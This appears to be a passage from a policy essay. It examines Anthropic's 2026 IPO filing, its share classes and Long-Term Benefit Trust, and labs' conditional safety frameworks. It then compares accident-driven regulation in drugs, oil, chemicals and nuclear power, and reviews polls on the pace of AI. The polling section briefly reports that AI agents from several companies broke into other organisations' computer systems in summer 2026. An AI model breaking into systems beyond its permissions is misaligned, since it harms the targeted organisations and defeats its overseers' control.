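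Legal caution can also make a company sound less worried than it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

The risk section runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms such as lost jobs and rogue agents appear there only as possible costs to Anthropic. In the earlier $20 million example, investors would learn about the company's $15 million share of the expected harm but not the $85 million that falls on outsiders. But a prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission is weak evidence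 of how much Anthropic cares about anyone else. Chakravorti accepts this purpose and wants a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover the harm to outsiders.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

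This gives the directors more freedom than directors of an ordinary company have. They may hold back a profitable model to protect hospital patients, even if they can't show that the delay will eventually make shareholders richer.

Delaware's statute obliges directors to do much less. It does not set how much weight each interest gets, and it protects a decision that is informed and free of conflicts of interest unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance those interests. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,000 shares. Patients harmed by a model could bring an ordinary liability claim, but they could not sue the directors for giving their interests too little weight.

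Delaware also requires the company to report regularly on how it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort instead of results.

### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The table draws on the filing and Lichtenberg’s *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

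| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

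Anthropic says that public investors will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Before the filing, The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the co-founders from shareholder pressure, citing two people familiar with the plan.

Shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, whether they want faster growth when the founders want to delay a model or more caution than the founders do. The founders also have a large financial interest of their own. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would still leave them with about $4 billion each.

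Unless most of the founders agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

### What the trust can and cannot stop

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the founders. Anthropic describes it as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust chooses most of the directors, so it could in principle install a board that would stop a release or replace Amodei as chief executive. Its share gives it no vote on other shareholder matters and no direct say over model releases.

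Four of the five trustee seats are filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety among other fields, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

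The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by a writer using the name loops (2026), described the board in early October, before the listing. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors but had left one seat empty, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he and the other two shareholder-elected directors could outvote the trust's directors until it filled the seat.

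Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as loops points out, so outsiders cannot fully check the trust's position.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a board's legal power may not be enough to withstand pressure from staff and investors. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that Altman was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's public investors cannot vote its board out, but they could still press it to change course, and its staff could threaten to leave as OpenAI's did. Employees who own shares would also see by the next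 morning how a boardroom fight had affected the share price.

### Money and the pressure to grow

Anthropic is not short of money today. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A reported loss of about $80 billion came from accounting, because notes that convert into Anthropic's shares rose in value as the company did. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%.

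The company's promises to buy computing power are far larger. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The cash he counts would cover about a sixth of that, or about a quarter if the company had also received all the money from the share sale. Contracts like these usually run for years, so Anthropic doesn't need all the money at once, but it has committed to spending that only makes sense if revenue keeps growing quickly.

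Investors expect the same. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's standards. He blames a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others.

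If a few months of weaker models can slow growth this much, a long safety delay could be very expensive. Shareholders could not vote the founders out over the delay, but a falling share price would make it harder to raise more money and to keep staff whose pay depends on that price.

### Slowing down and automating research

In its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it has called for industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development, so that capabilities do not advance faster than safety work. It warns that these standards would also apply to Anthropic and could slow its growth. Lansing (2026) reproduces these passages in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, along with a more general statement that the company supports rules that could hold it back "relative to competitors".

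The company is much less willing to slow down alone. Amodei has argued for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the rest of the plan only if the industry does. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a similar position in June, days after filing confidentially for the listing. It suggested that a slowdown might help the world if other developers agreed and somebody could enforce it.

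This is how a company would behave in Gan's model, where a common rule hurts each company far less than waiting alone. But Anthropic also depends on the practice it wants to limit. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still race until one exists, and its conduct in the meantime would look much like that of a company that did not want the limit.

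Asking for rules does at least expose Anthropic to political backlash. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company fears its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Anthropic does not offer to tone those positions down, and says it expects to keep backing political groups and speaking about AI policy. The warning is more than boilerplate, since the company was already in court with the Pentagon over limits it had set on military use of Claude.

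Anthropic also says that regulators have used its safety disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than less transparent competitors. If so, a company can lower its regulatory risk by publishing less, which would leave officials less informed.

Lansing is more suspicious of the company's lobbying. She cites a Politico report that Anthropic had quietly promoted its own bill in Congress that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. She thinks this suggests the company wants to keep control of regulation. Still, a power to block releases would be a real constraint on Anthropic.

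### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that specifies which safeguards models need as they become more dangerous. All three companies have reserved the option to do less if competitors do less.

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. A footnote added in October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the general promise to pause and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set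 the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new version still provides for a delay if the company's leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Under a clause added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on the grounds that the danger has already risen and its own precautions can prevent less of it. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

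The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser and set no conditions like OpenAI's. The company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do little for society unless every developer of dangerous models uses them.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because the company has to announce when it uses the clause. But all three companies decide for themselves whether a rival is careless enough to justify a change, and they often know little about that rival's internal safeguards.

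In Gan's model, catastrophe became less likely even when only one company slowed down, which gives some reason to think that one company's caution can help. However, the model assumes that the companies are equally careful, so it cannot test Anthropic's claim that a pause would let more dangerous developers take the lead.

### Does safety help the business or give way to it?

Some of the filing supports the view that safety and profit overlap. Anthropic says any safety controversy or incident, even one that was not its fault, could seriously damage its business. Like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, companies that build Claude into their own products bear the losses when it makes mistakes, so they have reason to prefer a reliable supplier. Researchers who worry about AI may also prefer to work for a company that shares their concern. Investors bought the shares despite the warnings, at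 a price above the planned range of $70 to $78.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic compromises on safety when it threatens the company's position. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing less careful rivals. It supports pacing AI development mainly as a rule for all companies, and it relies on automating research that it says could advance faster than its safety work. The Pentagon dispute is evidence against the most cynical version of this view, because Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and lost federal business as a result.

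The two views fit different kinds of risk. Customers reward Anthropic for preventing failures they would notice, so it can protect them and still make money. But they don't reward a six-month delay that mostly protects strangers, and a rival could use those months to take their business. Public shareholders cannot order the founders to skip that delay, so skipping it would be the founders' choice.

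## Accidents and regulation in drugs, oil, chemicals and nuclear power

Customers and shareholders give an AI company little reason to protect strangers, a problem other dangerous industries faced first. Drug makers, oil shippers, chemical companies and nuclear operators each changed how they worked after an accident. Two of the accidents revived stalled bills in Congress, and the other two led companies to set up their own safety programmes.

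| Accident | Already in place | Main response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide birth defects, on US front pages from July 1962 | A stalled drug bill and an agency that could refuse unsafe drugs | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 3 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | 14 years of deadlock over oil-spill bills | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months |
| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | A national trade association | Responsible Care in the US, October 1989 | 4 years 10 months |
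| Three Mile Island reactor accident, March 1979 | A federal nuclear regulator | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, December 1979 | 9 months |

### Why many disasters change little

*After Disaster*, by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares the politics of four kinds of focusing event: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The idea of a focusing event comes from John Kingdon, who argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and that policy changes when all three briefly come together. A disaster can supply the problem and shift the mood, but for policy to change, somebody must already have a proposal.

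Many disasters change little. If no organised group is ready to use the event, news coverage can end before anyone drafts a bill. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events, such as major disasters, change which issues dominate debate in their field, but that some groups then try to limit attention to an issue while others try to expand it.

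The kind of harm also affects the political response to an accident. The *Exxon Valdez* left oil on beaches and seabirds, where television cameras could film it. Birkland concludes that the Three Mile Island reactor accident had less concrete political results because its harm was much harder to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

People also remember the disasters that changed the law and forget the others. These four cases are famous partly because the law changed afterward, so they are weak evidence of how often accidents lead to reform.

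### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

American drug law had followed this pattern before. From 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked with Congress to replace a weak 1906 law, but the bills stalled. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a chemical relative of antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The company that sold it had tested its taste and colour but not its safety, and the law did not require safety tests. In 1938 Congress passed a new law that made companies show a drug was safe before selling it, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

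The 1938 law had no general requirement that drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver came to that problem while investigating drug prices. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes 17 months of hearings in which senators learned, for example, that the company Upjohn charged 14 cents for a diabetes tablet that cost one cent to make. A former drug executive also testified that some products did not work.

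Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required drug companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years for a fee of 8%. The companies ran magazine advertisements defending the patent system and portrayed the bill as a communist attack on free enterprise. The American Medical Association, which got much of its income from drug companies' advertising, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to remove anything from the bill, and the Kennedy administration stopped supporting it.

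Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960, its American licensee applied to the FDA for approval to sell it. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, judged the evidence inadequate and withheld approval for more than a year while the company pressed her and her superiors. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

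American newspapers paid little attention to thalidomide until July 1962, when Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, as the FDA's historian recalls in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Congress passed a revised bill on 10 October. The birth defects had been public knowledge in Germany for more than half a year before the leak, so the speed of the American response owed a lot to Kefauver's effort to pass his bill.

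The law's main provision, a requirement to prove that drugs were effective, came from the hearings and had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under the 1938 law. Other provisions dealt with failures that thalidomide had exposed. The company had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors as an experiment, and they had passed it on to nearly 20,000 patients. The FDA found 17 American babies with defects linked to the drug, and about ten of those cases involved these supplies. Under the new law the FDA supervised trials more closely, and patients in most trials had to give informed consent. The law also stopped drugs from going on sale automatically if the agency did not object within 60 days.

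Kefauver lost the patent and price provisions that had been his original purpose. Thalidomide made people afraid that drugs could harm them, but it did not weaken the industry's case on prices.

The law brought substantial, lasting change. It required the FDA to review drugs that the agency had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and the FDA found that about a third of them did not work. The law had passed in three months, but the agency was still finishing that review in 1984, more than two decades later. Wilkening notes that proving effectiveness also made new drugs slower to develop, and critics argued for years that Americans were getting medicines later than people in other countries. That dispute faded after 1992, when companies began paying fees to fund the FDA's reviews and the agency agreed to meet targets for completing them.

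### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. According to Birkland, public anger over the damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress. Lawmakers had spent much of that time arguing about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws on who pays for a spill. In 1986 they had created a national cleanup fund but had not authorised anyone to use it.

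President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. It put the fund into operation, let states keep their stricter laws and raised the usual limit on a large tanker owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton. It also required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull would not necessarily release oil. Shipowners had until 2015 to retire the last single-hulled tankers from American waters.

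The double-hull requirement was a common rule, since it applied to foreign tankers visiting American ports as well as to American ones, and the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar rule for the rest of the world in 1992. Its effect is hard to measure because large tanker spills were already becoming less frequent. Worldwide, they fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to nine in the 1980s, about eight in the 1990s and about three in the 2000s, so some of the later improvement would probably have come without the Act.

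### Why companies regulate themselves when a law threatens

Companies that expect a law sometimes change their behavior before it passes. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a game between polluting firms and the residents affected by the pollution. The firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Residents then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law.

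In a simplified version, suppose a law would bring residents cleaner air worth $100 million to them, and winning it would cost them $30 million in campaigning, for a net gain of $70 million. If the firms voluntarily clean up enough to bring residents $75 million of benefit, residents are better off not campaigning. The firms then clean up less than the law would have required and avoid the expense of lobbying against it.

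If campaigning would cost residents $120 million, they would never do it, and the firms would not need to clean up anything. If it would cost only $2 million, the firms would have to offer almost as much cleanup as the law would require, and they might prefer to fight. Firms therefore clean up the most voluntarily when a law is a serious threat but campaigning is still expensive enough that a smaller cleanup can prevent a campaign.

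Both sides can gain when firms clean up voluntarily, because neither pays for a political fight. But Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot undo the cleanup, as when they build a cleaner factory. A promise to test future AI models is much easier to withdraw once lawmakers have lost interest. Firms also do less when they act separately, because each would rather have its rivals pay for the cleanup that prevents a new law.

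Between 1987 and 1992 American factories cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 40%, although these releases were not regulated at the time. States where more people belonged to two large environmental groups had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped, even after a statistical correction for the possibility that pollution affects membership. This supports the idea that firms respond to a threat of regulation, but states with many environmentalists may differ from others in ways that the analysis missed.

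Better information probably made the threat more serious. A 1986 law, passed partly because of Bhopal, required factories to report their toxic releases, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. Companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value the day the figures came out, and those whose shares fell most later cut emissions more than similar firms, according to two studies that Maxwell and colleagues cite. Investors may have expected cleanup bills and new laws, so these losses don't necessarily contradict the evidence that polluters suffer little purely reputational damage.

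### Bhopal and the test of Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company could hurt others that had been careful.

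Canada's chemical industry introduced a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the main American trade association adopted its own version in October 1989, four months after the government published the figures on toxic releases. The association required every member to join and to follow more than 100 management practices, but members set their own pollution targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

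King and Lenox tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used government data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. By 1996, 160 of those companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

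Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to the rest of their sector. When King and Lenox instead tracked changes within each company, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this is a weak test because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The evidence that it slowed improvement is less certain.

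The industry still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. The programme may have put outside pressure on non-members while shielding members from it. Pressure from published data and possible new laws could also explain why emissions fell across the industry even though the code did little to reduce members' emissions.

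Members might have looked worse at first only because they reported their emissions more honestly. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) also found that members did not cut pollution relative to comparable plants. The study covered 3,278 plants up to 2001 and used methods meant to account for differences between companies that chose to join and those that did not.

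*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care required all members to obtain third-party certification from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes need both impartial checks and outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of a law. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 can be judged by the same two conditions.

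### Three Mile Island and the nuclear operators

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most later studies found no measurable effect on local people's health. But nuclear operators knew that a worse accident at any plant could lead the government to close every plant. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant and reports the results to the operating company's chief executive.

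Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign that a plant is running badly, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also imposed many new requirements after the accident, so the improvement was not all due to INPO. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, nevertheless judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

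Rees also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its findings about a plant to the NRC, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO's inspectors could therefore lose its income from the plant, while a chemical company that neglected Responsible Care risked little more than embarrassment. King and Lenox suggest that the threat of NRC action may explain why INPO worked better than Responsible Care.

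INPO also had fewer companies to watch, and government regulation limited the competition between them. An operator that shared a safety lesson or shut a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose its customers to another. There are also few frontier AI companies, but they compete fiercely, so a similar institute would find it harder to get them to share what they know or accept a delay.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

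A government can also respond to an accident in a way that causes more harm than it prevents. People notice harm more when it happens all at once. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) gives the example of French road accidents, which kill more than 3,000 people a year but cause less alarm than rare plane and train crashes. One filmed crash of a driverless car can likewise get more attention than the many crashes that human drivers would have caused.

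Germany's response to the Fukushima accident in Japan is the best-studied case. After protests going back to the 1970s and fallout from Chernobyl in 1986, an earlier German government had agreed to close all the country's reactors by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the lives of the newest ones. After the accident on 11 March 2011, about 250,000 people protested across Germany. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors immediately, and within three months it had returned to a version of the earlier plan. The accident revived a policy that campaigners had won a decade before, much as thalidomide revived Kefauver's bill.

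Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had kept running. They trained a computer model on hourly records of electricity demand, prices, weather and power-plant output to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They also estimated how much extra pollution this caused around each power plant and how many people breathed it.

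The result was about 1,100 additional deaths a year in Germany, a cost of $8.7 billion at $7.9 million per death. Higher production costs added $1.6 billion and carbon emissions $1.8 billion, for a total of about $12 billion a year. The benefit was a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, worth around $3 per megawatt-hour that the reactors would have produced, or less than $200 million a year, by standard estimates.

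Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the published version. Even the lower figure is roughly twenty times the estimated benefit. Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, blames the phase-out for 19,200 premature deaths in total, but it assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost output and so leaves out the imports.

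Germany built a great deal of wind and solar power, which defenders of the phase-out say replaced the reactors. If the reactors had stayed open, however, that power could have replaced coal instead. The defence is stronger if the phase-out led Germany to build renewables faster. The study assumes they would have grown just as much without it, so it would then exaggerate the harm. The Toulouse School of Economics accepts that the study's assumptions are open to criticism and may overstate the costs, but thinks the gap is too large for such errors to explain.

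People can also reasonably fear a nuclear accident more than the same number of deaths spread across a country, because an accident can force a whole region to evacuate for years. In 2015, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. But deaths from coal pollution put little pressure on politicians, because hardly anyone could know that a particular plant's pollution had killed a relative.

The German government decided without any assessment of costs and benefits. In the United States, Kefauver's hearings had produced more than 10,000 pages of testimony, including evidence that some drugs did not work, before thalidomide reached the front pages. Both governments acted within months because a plan was ready, but only the American plan was based on an inquiry into the harm it was meant to prevent.

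## What polls say about AI and whether governments follow public opinion

Germany's government closed its nuclear reactors with the support of most Germans. Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but few rank AI among the country's main problems, which makes it easier for politicians to ignore that preference.

### Five polls on the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. Across the polls, 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or companies should slow down or stop.

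| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Stop development 12%, slow down development 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up development 7% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Too quickly 59%, about the right pace 33%, too slowly 6%, don't know 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
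| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Too quickly 71%, about the right pace 21%, too slowly 1%, don't know 7% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down until safety can be evaluated 47%, current pace 14%, move faster 5%, don't know or no answer 4% |

Fox asked about the "use" of AI, while the others asked about its development or progress. Fox was also the only one of the five to poll before the summer, when AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems.

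### How the wording may change the result

CBS and Quinnipiac asked within two weeks of each other what AI companies should do, and got the lowest and highest figures. CBS asked about "the speed of A.I. research and development" and gave no reason for changing it. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and added "until their safety can be evaluated" to the options of stopping and slowing down.

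That phrase gives respondents a reason to slow down and makes stopping sound temporary. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose to stop and 14% wanted to keep the current pace, compared with 12% and 37% in CBS's poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's figures support that conclusion less clearly.

The 22-point gap between the polls is too large to be explained by chance. Their margins of error are 2.5 and 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 4.3 points (the square root of 2.5² + 3.5²). But the wording may not explain the whole gap. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, YouGov uses an online panel of volunteers, and there was a week of news between the two polls. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the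 same sample.

Fox's polls show a similar gap. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. A month later, only 59% told Fox that AI was moving too quickly. The December question had no middle option, while in January a third of voters chose "about the right pace", and people who give that answer can still favour careful development.

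Few of these questions include the downsides of a slowdown. One exception is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". People might answer differently if a slowdown meant a later cancer drug or a smaller pension.

A legislator also can't tell from the majorities which law to write. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Limits on who can use a model would better address the first worry, and limits on how fast companies build more capable models might better address the second.

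### Differences between the parties

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 64% | 54% | 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | Counted with the party they lean towards |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 82% | 59% | 74% |

Most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast in three of these four polls. Quinnipiac did not publish party figures for its question.

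Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on AI. In a poll for *The Economist* in late July, YouGov (2026) found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the figure had risen 14 points among Democrats but only three among Republicans. Between the two polls, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats used his position against him in the midterm campaign. This could explain the change, since many people take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support. However, YouGov sampled adult citizens in July and registered voters in October, so the results are not strictly comparable.

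AI is still less partisan than most subjects in American politics. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 points or more on immigration, inflation and the economy.

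Neither party has the public's confidence on AI. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that in July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The next-highest share for any issue was 33%, on the budget deficit. AP-NORC's September poll found that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026).

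### How much opinion has changed

Large majorities wanted slower AI development long before the summer of 2026. In August 2023, 72% of voters said they would prefer it in a YouGov poll for a group that campaigns on AI risk (collected in Public Citizen, 2026). In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In YouGov's polls for *The Economist*, the share was 71% in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 63% in July and 71% in October. Any upward trend in these numbers is hard to distinguish from noise.

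Annenberg has better evidence of change because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, but the 95% confidence interval in Annenberg's second report is −2.1 to +7.2 points, so there may have been no change. Opposition to building data centres nearby showed a clear rise, from 49% to 61%, with an interval of +6.9 to +16.6 points. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, so its figures don't capture most of the reaction to the summer's break-ins.

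Other repeated surveys suggest that attitudes to AI are slowly becoming more negative. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66% in October, six points higher than in December 2025. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%.

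### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half were more concerned in the United States and Italy, compared with 16% in South Korea. In the United States, 44% trusted their own government to regulate AI well, compared with a median of 55% across the countries surveyed.

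British opinion has moved in a similar direction to American opinion. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% of people in the UK said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. Neither survey asked whether AI was moving too fast, so the results can't be compared directly with those of the five American polls. Both surveys also predate the 2026 break-ins.

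### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Far fewer people name AI as a top issue than these majorities would suggest, although the number depends heavily on how many issues they can name. In July, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Economic issues drew 29% of answers, and AI was not among the subjects that reached 4%.

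Navigator, a polling project that advises progressive groups, lets people choose five priorities from a list. In October, 21% chose AI, about the same as crime or taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. When AP-NORC let people mark as many issues as they liked that month, 35% called AI one of the most important for their vote, and 85% said the same of the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, while 8 in 10 wanted lowering the cost of living to be one.

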